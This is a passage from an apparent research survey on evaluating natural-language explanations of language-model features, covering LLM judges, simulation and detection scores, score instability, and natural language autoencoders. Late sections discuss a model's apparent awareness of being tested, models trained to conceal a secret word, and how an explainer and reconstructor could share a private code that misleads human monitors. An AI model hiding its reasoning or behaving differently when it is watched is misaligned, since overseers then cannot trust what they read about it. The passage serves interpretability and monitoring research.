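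- a model and a person: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

The individual traits are better evidence. All three models favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, after adjusting for length, while people tended to favour the latter. Random errors can weaken a preference but not reverse it. The models also preferred refusals of harmful requests more often than people did, and GPT-5.1 chose answers by OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Part of that 12-point gap probably comes from the disagreement over refusals rather than self-preference.

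On questions from Reddit's academic and legal forums, GPT-5.1 agreed with users about 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so noise can't explain the result. Users preferred shorter, more casual answers to academic questions, and GPT-5.1 preferred the opposite. The low figure could also come from a problem in the data, such as how votes were converted into preferences.

Wedgwood and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results describe taste. A feature explanation can be right or wrong, and clear evidence might outweigh a judge's taste. But when two explanations fit the evidence about equally well, a preference for concrete wording could determine which one the judge picks.

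### People as judges

Human preferences are also an inconsistent standard. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on seven sets of human preferences and found that some of them conflict. Reddit users like jokes and informal language, but annotators for two other datasets dislike them. Being definite and unqualified raises an answer's chance of winning by 8 percentage points on Reddit, whereas expressing a definite opinion lowers it by 8 points in PRISM, a dataset about values and controversial topics. Refusing a request lowers the chance by 31 points on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, but people in another dataset preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests.

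The conflicts between these datasets show that a claim that people preferred something is incomplete unless it says which people and what they were asked to do. One group might want a plain label they can understand at once, and another might want every detail that could help them debug a model. The conflicts don't prove that different groups would judge feature labels differently, because the datasets also differ in their topics and answers.

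People also make mistakes on questions with a right answer, as the crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* did when they only had to say whether an image contained a named concept. Choosing between two explanations is harder because a worker has to find the pattern and then compare both explanations with it.

Researchers sometimes use judges with more training for this reason. Lee and colleagues judged the explanations themselves, and Avrahamy and colleagues used three graduate students. Experts may know better what to look for, such as a feature that responds only to the word after a comma. But neither group gave the same comparisons to non-experts, so their results don't show how much expertise helps. Experts who have worked on one of the methods may also recognise its style, even when nobody tells them which method produced each explanation.

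*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o and a Mistral model as judges of explanations for a small classifier of iris flowers. Each judge first used the explanation to predict the flower's label, then rated how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy the explanation was. The paper concludes that models could give useful ratings of this kind but were not ready to replace people. Both models are now old, so this conclusion is less useful than the study's design, which measures both whether an explanation helps someone predict correctly and whether they like it.

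### How researchers validate judges of feature explanations

Researchers usually validate a model judge by checking that it agrees with people. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each new description with the existing one on Neuronpedia, an online reference for features, and scored the match from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

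To check these scores, one person judged 100 pairs of new descriptions. The two descriptions in each pair were of different features, and each appeared beside its feature's Neuronpedia description. The person chose the better new description or called them equally good, and the researchers compared these judgments with GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the two descriptions.

- On 64 pairs, the person and the judge made the same choice.
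- On 3 pairs, they made opposite choices.
- On the other 33, one of them declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

Li and colleagues gave partial credit for small differences, such as when the person saw a tie and the judge scored the two descriptions 1.0 and 0.75. This raised the agreement to 81.25%. The judge's finer scale probably explains many of the 33 mismatches, and three direct conflicts in 100 is few.

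However, this test was easier than comparing two explanations of the same feature. The two descriptions in a pair belonged to different features, so one might match its reference almost perfectly while the other was completely unrelated to its own. Two explanations of the same feature are often much closer in quality. The test also had only one annotator, so it can't measure how often two people would have agreed.

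The reference descriptions are a bigger limitation. The judge is prompted to assess whether a new description accurately states when the feature activates, but it is given only that description and the Neuronpedia one. Without any activations, it can check only whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. If the Neuronpedia description is wrong, a correct new description will get a low score.

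The judge gave one correct description a score of 0 when the reference description was wrong. The feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The trained model described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", while Neuronpedia's reference described it as technical terms about computation. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that scored 0, they traced about 43.5% to poor reference descriptions and 11% to errors by the judge. Only about 27% were clear failures of the trained model, and the rest involved features that activate too rarely to describe well. These shares apply only to descriptions that scored 0, not to Neuronpedia's descriptions as a whole.

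Avrahamy and colleagues' validation is more relevant to head-to-head judgments, because the students and the model judge compared two explanations of the same neuron and had a real passage to check them against. Gemini's verdicts on that evidence resembled the students', but the same passage could have misled both, so the agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

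An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model or feature does. For example, "technical terms about computation" is a plausible description of a language model feature, but it was unfaithful for the feature that responds to "rather than". Agreement between judges shows that they find the same explanations plausible. To measure how well judges detect unfaithful explanations, researchers need cases where they already know whether the explanation is faithful.

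*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) builds such cases from written rules, such as those for public housing and student aid in the United States. A program can work out exactly why these rules lead to a denial. In one case, a family had assets above the limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a denial. A language model explained that the family's assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be denied because of the home.

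Arunkumar V calls an explanation valid if some change to the facts it cites would get the request approved. Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations, written by 20 models, of denials that had several causes. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing the facts it cited would get the request approved, and its overall quality.

The standard way to measure how well such ratings separate valid from invalid explanations is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one valid and one invalid explanation at random. Then

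AUROC = P(valid one has the higher rating) + ½ × P(ratings are equal)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If a judge approves 90% of valid explanations and 80% of invalid ones, and can only approve or reject, the AUROC is

0.9 × 0.2 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.55

| Judge | Explanations with 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, would the change work | AUROC, overall quality |
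|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges rated most explanations as correct, and these ratings barely distinguished the valid ones from the invalid ones. Many of the invalid explanations, such as the one about the family's assets, are true, so the judges were right to rate them as correct.

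Arunkumar V also tested the detection of false reasons more directly, by checking whether each explanation named at least one real cause of the denial. The judges' truth ratings separated explanations that did from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56. This measure is also imperfect, because an explanation with one real cause and one invented cause would pass, while a careful judge might mark it down. But a judge that reliably noticed false reasons should have scored well above 0.56.

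Asking whether the change would work gave far better results with two of the three judges. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 on this question, whether it answered it alone or together with the other two. The question is about a specific consequence that the judge can work out from the rules. A weak judge can still do poorly on it, as Qwen3.8-27B did with a score of 0.67.

The overall quality ratings are the most encouraging result here for preference judgments, because choosing the better of two explanations is also an overall judgment. The ratings did well partly because the judge gave them right after answering a question about consequences. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality separately, its AUROC on the same 700 explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89, which is still high.

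But a judge could also score well on this test by preferring explanations that cite more facts. Such explanations are more likely to be valid, and one that cites every fact the applicant can change is always valid. Among explanations of the same case, counting the cited facts gave an AUROC of 0.87. Feature explanations are different because an extra claim can make them worse.

Self-preference made little difference to these results. Leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. But each judge had written only a twentieth of the explanations, so even a strong self-preference might not have shown up.

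Arunkumar V's judges rated explanations of decisions one at a time rather than choosing between descriptions of features. However, an AUROC of 0.56 means that a random valid explanation would be rated higher than a random invalid one 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Seeing both texts together might help a judge notice what one leaves out, but it might also lead the judge to pick the more confident text when both seem correct.

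The lesson that "is this true?" is a poor question carries over more easily. A judge can truthfully answer yes when asked whether "trains" describes the neuron that responds to trains and invertebrates. Asking whether the neuron should also respond to a picture of a beetle would be more useful, because running the network gives the answer. Judges should not be expected to reach an AUROC of 0.97 on such questions, though, because they would have only examples of the neuron's activations, whereas the judges of denied requests could work out the consequences from written rules.

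Researchers could test a judge of feature explanations on neurons with known functions, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with their measures. For a neuron that stands for "dog", they could pair the correct description in turn with one that is too narrow, too broad or unrelated, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. A judge that easily rejects "bicycle" but often prefers "golden retriever" or "animal" could catch gross errors but would be too unreliable to compare two good explainers.

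## Scoring explanations by how well they predict activations

The main alternative to counting preferences is to predict a feature's activations from its explanation and score the explanation by how accurate the predictions are. This avoids asking a judge for an opinion. If a feature responds to legal clauses, someone who has read only the words "legal clauses" should be able to predict where in a new passage the feature will activate. Running the network on the passage then shows whether they were right.

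### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard predictive score as part of OpenAI's work on GPT-2. They called it simulation, and it works as follows:

1. A scorer, originally GPT-4, reads the explanation and a passage, but not the true activations.
2. For every token in the passage, it predicts an activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
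3. The researchers run the network on the same passage to get the true activations.
4. They compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers, pooling the tokens of all passages.

This is the same correlation as in the dog example, with the predicted activation p in place of the presence of the concept:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose a passage has four tokens with true activations of 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. Both lists average 2.5, so

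r = 55/√(43 × 75) ≈ 0.97

The scorer missed the weak response on the last token, but this lowers the score only slightly because most of the variation comes from the third token. Predicting 0, 0, 1 and 0 would give the same score, since correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions. Putting the 10 on the second token instead of the third would give a score of −0.44.

The earlier correlations for the dog neuron covered all 50,000 images, but simulation takes too much compute to run on that many inputs. Bills and colleagues therefore reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. A broad explanation can score well on such a mixture, as "animal" did for the dog neuron, and EleutherAI describes simulation as biased towards recall for this reason.

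Atkinson and Feucht report that the original scores averaged only 0.147 for neurons in one layer. Bills and colleagues then tried changing the unit to fit the explanation. They wrote an explanation for a random direction in that layer, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the scorer's predictions more closely, and repeated the two steps. The resulting directions averaged 0.718. A numerical score makes this optimisation possible, whereas a win rate doesn't show how to change the direction. Because the directions were chosen for their scores, 0.718 does not estimate how well typical parts of the network can be explained.

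### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are inactive on almost all tokens, so predicting exact activations may be unnecessary. Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a way to sort passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't, and they propose two scores based on this idea that require less compute.

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the explanation describes those tokens. An explanation can score well on fuzzing if it names the right words but misses the contexts in which they matter, and it can score well on detection if it gives the right context but points to the wrong word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

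Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 70B as the scorer, would cost an estimated $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost an estimated $3,600 if the scorer predicts all activations in one pass, which requires access to its token probabilities, and $18,700 if it writes them out one by one.

A common way to summarise the answers is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

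Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 have 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones. A scorer that always answers yes would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the number of inactive passages, but not for how easy they are. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 passages mention rivers and another 1,500 mention lakes or canals but no rivers. If the scorer applies each label perfectly to random active and inactive passages, the expected detection scores are:

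| Label | Feature responds to rivers only | Feature responds to rivers, lakes and canals |
|---|---|---|
| "rivers" | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "rivers, lakes and canals" | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The label that is too narrow loses 0.30, but the one that is too broad loses less than 0.01. The broad label's correlation with the feature over all passages is only 0.63, but a random inactive passage is rarely about a lake or a canal, so the label's extra words seldom cause a mistake. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work. Passages chosen to distinguish the two labels would help a scorer as much as a judge.

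Detection and fuzzing scores agree fairly well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages, on a scale from 1 ("not related") to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the ratings measure something closer to recall than to precision, so we can't use them to check whether the scores detect explanations that are too broad.

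### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

A single number doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation. FADE, a framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025, therefore has separate scores for separate faults. Three of them concern activations:

- **Clarity** starts from the explanation. A language model writes new texts that fit it, and the score measures how much more strongly these activate the feature than ordinary texts do.
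- **Responsiveness** uses existing texts. A language model labels which of them contain the concept, and the score measures how well the feature's activations separate those texts from the rest.
- **Purity** measures whether the feature's high activations are reserved for the concept. As van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe it, a model labels each text 0, 1 or 2 for the concept. The texts are then ranked by activation, and the score is the average precision going down the ranking.

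The dog neuron shows how clarity, responsiveness and purity differ. With the label "golden retriever", clarity is high because new pictures of golden retrievers would all activate the neuron. Responsiveness, measured by AUC, is also high at 0.99, because golden retrievers activate the neuron and nearly all other images do not. But only a tenth of the images that activate the neuron show golden retrievers, so purity is 0.10. A researcher who looked only at clarity and responsiveness would miss that the label is too narrow. The label "animal" has a responsiveness of 0.55, since most animals leave the neuron inactive, and a purity of 0.28. The label "dog" scores 1.00 on both responsiveness and purity.

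Clarity has an advantage over scores that rely on existing text when a concept is rare. A sample of 10,000 passages may contain no examples of the concept, but a language model can write as many as needed. However, the model will probably write typical examples, and a feature may respond differently to unusual ones.

### What prediction fixes

Predictive scores avoid several problems of preference voting. The scorer sees one explanation at a time, so it can't favour the first or second position. It predicts activations instead of choosing the better text, so a confident tone, familiar style or padding helps only if it changes the predictions. Unlike a win rate, a predictive score also shows when two explanations are both useless, because both will have a correlation near 0 or a balanced accuracy near 50%.

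Predictive scores from a wide sample of activations can also reveal faults that don't show up in the top examples. Paulo and colleagues scored explanations of more than 500 features on 100 inactive and 100 active passages, with ten active passages from each tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from the top examples alone were good at ruling out inactive passages but missed many of the weaker activations, a fault that a test on only the top examples would not have revealed. Explanations written from the whole range covered more of the weak activations but were sometimes too broad.

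The scorer is still a language model, and it will give a low score to a correct explanation that it can't apply, even one written by an expert. Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 70B for the same explanations, although the two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores. A low simulation score may therefore be due to the scorer rather than the explanation.

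Predictive scores also don't measure how usable an explanation is. Paulo and colleagues note that their scores don't account for length, although they think shorter explanations are generally more useful. The scores don't solve the problem of shared labels either, since "plural nouns" could predict the activations of all 101 features with that label.

OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation might do very poorly on unfamiliar text because it only describes a correlation. The explanation also covers only what the neuron responds to, not how it affects the model's output. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model more likely to write a capital letter next, but researchers can find this out only by changing the neuron and observing the output.

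### Scores that change with the pipeline

The most serious practical objection is that a feature's score may depend more on how researchers ran the test than on the feature or its explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the evaluation while changing one step at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanations, or the wording of the explanations. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed to test about 250 active features in each experiment, always with Gemini Flash as the scorer.

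They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between features, and V_within is the variance of one feature's score when the test changes. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score across tests. It is about 0 if the differences between features are all noise, though estimates can fall slightly below that. The researchers call values under 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

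| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

In the bottom row, rewording an explanation hardly changed its simulation or detection score, so both scores seem to depend on what an explanation means and not on how it is written. Judges in preference studies often fail this test. Fuzzing also fails it, even though it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. Fuzzing may have failed because its scores were close together. When features' scores barely differ, even small changes in them produce a low ICC.

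The second row is much worse. When the examples were redrawn at random, a feature's earlier simulation score did not predict its new one. For simulation, detection and purity scores alike, the top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Using a single draw to pick the best-explained features therefore amounts to picking them more or less at random.

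Averaging several draws can help, if there is some signal to begin with. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of k draws has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For detection on Pythia, where ρ is 0.18, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws. For simulation, the estimate of ρ is too close to zero to say whether any practical number of draws would be enough. Using more or longer passages in each draw might also help, since these passages were only 32 tokens long.

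Some of the instability in scores between collections of text may reflect real differences in how features behave. A feature that responds to program code, for example, will behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text, and this is harder to explain by the features' specialisation.

For every score and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the choice of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. The largest difference between any two designs was small to medium. It occurred on simulation, and the same two designs scored equally on fuzzing.

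Comparisons of averages can still be useful, because random noise in the scores of single features largely cancels out over hundreds of them. Changing the texts is a bigger problem because it can shift the average. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of texts, which is enough to hide a small difference between two papers that used different collections.

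These scores are better suited to comparing two explanations of the same feature than to comparing SAEs. Both explanations can be tested on the same passages, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. The high ICC for detection when the explainer changed also suggests that much of a score depends on how easy the feature is to explain, which cancels out when both explanations describe the same feature. But Van der Ben and colleagues did not measure the reliability of such paired differences.

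### High scores without the explanation

A second objection is that the test items may give away the answers. Chen tested this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), using simple rules that never use the explanation or the words of a passage. The main data were 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia.

The number of tokens the software marks can reveal whether an example is activating. In an activating example, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest one. A non-activating example has no such tokens, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens at random. That number is the average count of active tokens in the activating examples, rounded up. This count includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so it is usually larger than the number of marks in an activating example. On average, non-activating examples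 have 3.6 marks and activating ones have 1.9.

Chen's rule counts the marks in an example and predicts that the feature activates unless the count equals the fixed number for non-activating examples. For one feature, every non-activating example had two marks and every activating example had one, so the rule classified all 25 correctly. Over all runs, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the explanations.

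Chen gave the rule the fixed number, which a scorer would not normally know. A version without this number answers yes whenever an example has fewer marks than the run's maximum. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for another model, Gemma, the comparison was inconclusive.

Simulation data can have a similar problem. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating excerpts. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest, without using any explanation, gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the actual activations.

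OpenAI's original scoring sets contain a different shortcut. Because they combine top passages with random ones, a scorer can do well by recognising which passages are active overall, even if it has no idea which tokens are responsible. Chen separates the two skills with the formula

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages and r_b is the correlation between passage averages. The share of variance that lies between passages is η² for the true activations and η̂² for the predictions. A scorer that gave every token its passage's true average activation would have a correlation of exactly η. Over 400 of OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. The pooled score alone therefore can't show that GPT-4 could pick out the right tokens. However, a real scorer doesn't have access to the true averages, and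 an explanation that correctly names the topic of the top passages deserves some credit.

Chen's other tests suggest that the stored scores do not come from counting marks. When Chen gave the non-activating examples the same pattern of marks as the activating ones, the counting rule fell to chance (0.499), while the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, changed by only 0.001. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating examples 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. This could be because it used position or because those examples were harder to judge.

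Chen also did not find that the shortcuts had put features or SAEs in the wrong order. In the main test, on 49 features, simulation scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on excerpts cut at random positions. But the test was not sensitive. When Chen added a position cue to half of the features, the test did not detect the cue in any of 200 trials. Published rankings may therefore be right, but a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on such data is not by itself evidence of a good explanation.

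### Features of random networks

Chen also cites two 2026 studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, that tested predictive scores on features that should mean little. SAEs trained on language models with random weights, and SAEs built with random feature directions, scored close to ordinary trained SAEs.

The explanations of random features may be correct, so this result doesn't prove that the scores are broken. A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so one of its features might respond mainly to the word "river". The explanation "the word 'river'" would then predict that feature's activations well and deserve a high score.

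The result does rule out using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned in training. Preference judgments have the same limitation. A judge comparing two explanations of a random feature can correctly prefer the more accurate one, but the win rate would not show that the network had learned nothing.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to repeat the test with shuffled explanations, giving the scorer the explanation of a different feature. Any score that remains can't come from the explanation. Chen tested this on excerpts cut at random positions, using Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers, as the scorer. Its average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given the shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. A predictive score can therefore measure what an explanation contributes,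 at least when the excerpts don't give away the answer.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the best rule that ignores the explanation, and if the score with a shuffled explanation is not. The paper also recommends four changes to benchmarks:

- report the best explanation-free rule next to every score
- cut passages at random positions, so that the peak can be anywhere
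- mark non-activating examples in the same pattern as activating ones
- report how much of a simulation score comes from within passages

Matching the marks on activating and non-activating examples works because a rule that reads only the marks then has a balanced accuracy of ½, no better than chance. More generally, the balanced accuracy of such a rule is at most ½(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on the two sets of examples (0 if they are the same, 1 if they never overlap).

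These changes don't address the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found. They propose repeating the test with several random draws and reporting the ICC, along with the collection of texts, the number of draws and the explainer. They regard an ICC of 0.5 as the minimum for relying on a score.

Preference studies could also use the shuffled control, which doesn't require features with known functions. If a judge often prefers another feature's explanation to the feature's own, a 60% win rate for one explainer over another is weak evidence that its explanations are better.

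### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic extended the predictive idea with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which learn to write explanations by being scored on them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two language models. The verbalizer receives the full list of activations at one token and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to rebuild the list. An NLA therefore explains a model's whole state at one moment rather than a single feature.

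The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the true list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average over many tokens. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average gives 0.

Both models first learn from summaries of text written by Claude, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training then rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations, and penalizes it for drifting too far from its initial style. The penalty is included because the reconstruction score doesn't require the text to be readable English or its meaning to be connected to the activations. This second stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

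The explanations have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. But the explanations also contained many false statements about the model's input text.

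### How a false claim survives

In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the passage was about Korean historical records. The explanation correctly identified the subject but incorrectly said that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. Naming the annals may still have helped the reconstructor produce roughly the right activations, because they are associated with Korean history. Other false details may not affect the reconstruction, in which case removing them would not improve the score. Scoring by reconstruction therefore does little to stop the verbalizer from including either kind of false detail.

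Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could at least help find false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They advise reading the explanations for their general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

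*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested explanations from an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative instead of deleting it. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction clearly worse. The method misses some claims that matter, so 2% is a lower bound. But the reconstruction also survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and hardly at all on specific facts.

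*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes between identifying a state and describing it. A text can contain enough clues to pick out the right activations and still be wrong about what they represent. This argument applies even to the better-supported claims about natural language autoencoders (NLAs). NLA explanations mention testing more often when Claude is being tested than in normal use, and less often after researchers make the test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations would change in the same way if they merely represented how artificial the prompts looked.

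*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can settle such questions. If the verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would be just as good, but a person would read the opposite of the truth. The same is true of any consistent exchange of meanings, so explanations can score perfectly and still mislead every human reader.

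Simulation is less exposed to this problem. Its scorer is usually an ordinary language model that was not trained with the explainer, so the two had no chance to develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of such a code in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE.

### What later studies of NLAs found

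Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from NLA explanations. For about 95 conversations with each of two open models, a language model wrote a short true account of the conversation and several false versions with one or two details changed. Another model then tried to pick out the true account, using either the NLA explanation or the full transcript. The reported score measures improvement over mismatched evidence, where 0% means no improvement and 100% means a perfect ranking.

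With the explanation, the gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it was 92% to 100%. The explanations helped much more with telling which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. On false details, the explanations mostly left the details out or got them wrong. A private code doesn't seem to explain the poor results, at least for Qwen, because a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer did no worse at the task.

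*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same mixture of useful information and false detail in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A model that read only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations.

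When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude, so the increase may depend on the model or the training. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more reliable. Denamganaï cites an NLA that started from deliberately implausible summaries and reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, but made about a tenth as many plausible claims.

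Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, activations are equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations and has it remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy copy points north-east, the reconstructor can use "east or west" to settle on east. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but its reward still doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

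Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used models trained to conceal a secret word and gave the NLA the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. The resulting texts revealed the word for most of the models. The task suits NLAs because subtracting the original activations removes much of what the two models share, and a researcher can check a single word more easily than a paragraph of claims.

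A judge who reads the source passage could catch many of the false details that reconstruction scoring misses, as the claim-checking model did in Lek and colleagues' study. In this respect, comparing two NLA explanations directly may be more informative than comparing their reconstruction scores. But the judge can't use the passage to settle claims about the model's own processing. Denamganaï tested a case in which a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. A judge choosing between two of those explanations couldn't have known that both omitted the cause of the answer.

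## Scoring explanations by intervening on the feature

An explanation can earn a good predictive score by describing when a feature activates, without describing what the feature does. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs. The feature mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". Predictive scores and most head-to-head tests don't measure this effect. In Avrahamy and colleagues' test, for example, the judge saw passages that activate a neuron but nothing about how the neuron changes the model's output.

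A causal score measures how well an explanation matches what happens when researchers change the feature inside the model.

### Interventions and causal mediators

An intervention sets some part of a network's internal state to a chosen value while the network runs, and the later layers then compute their results from the new value. In ablation, researchers set a feature's activation to zero:

f ← 0

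In steering, they add the feature's direction d to the model's activations x, with a strength α that can be negative:

x ← x + α·d

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. For example, if a model can no longer complete contracts after researchers ablate the "legal clauses" feature, the model needed that feature. If steering with the feature makes the model write contract language in the middle of a recipe, the feature is enough to produce such language there.

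Interventions on SAE features need an extra control because an SAE reproduces a model's activations only approximately. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction changes the output even when no feature is edited. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited run with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction.

A part of the network is a causal mediator of a concept if the concept affects the output through that part. Suppose a neuron mediates the year mentioned in a text. If the text mentions 2023 and researchers give the neuron the activation it has for 2000, the model should continue as if the text had mentioned 2000. A neuron can fail this test even if its activation tracks the year perfectly, because the rest of the model may not use that information.

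### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, both with and without interventions. GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

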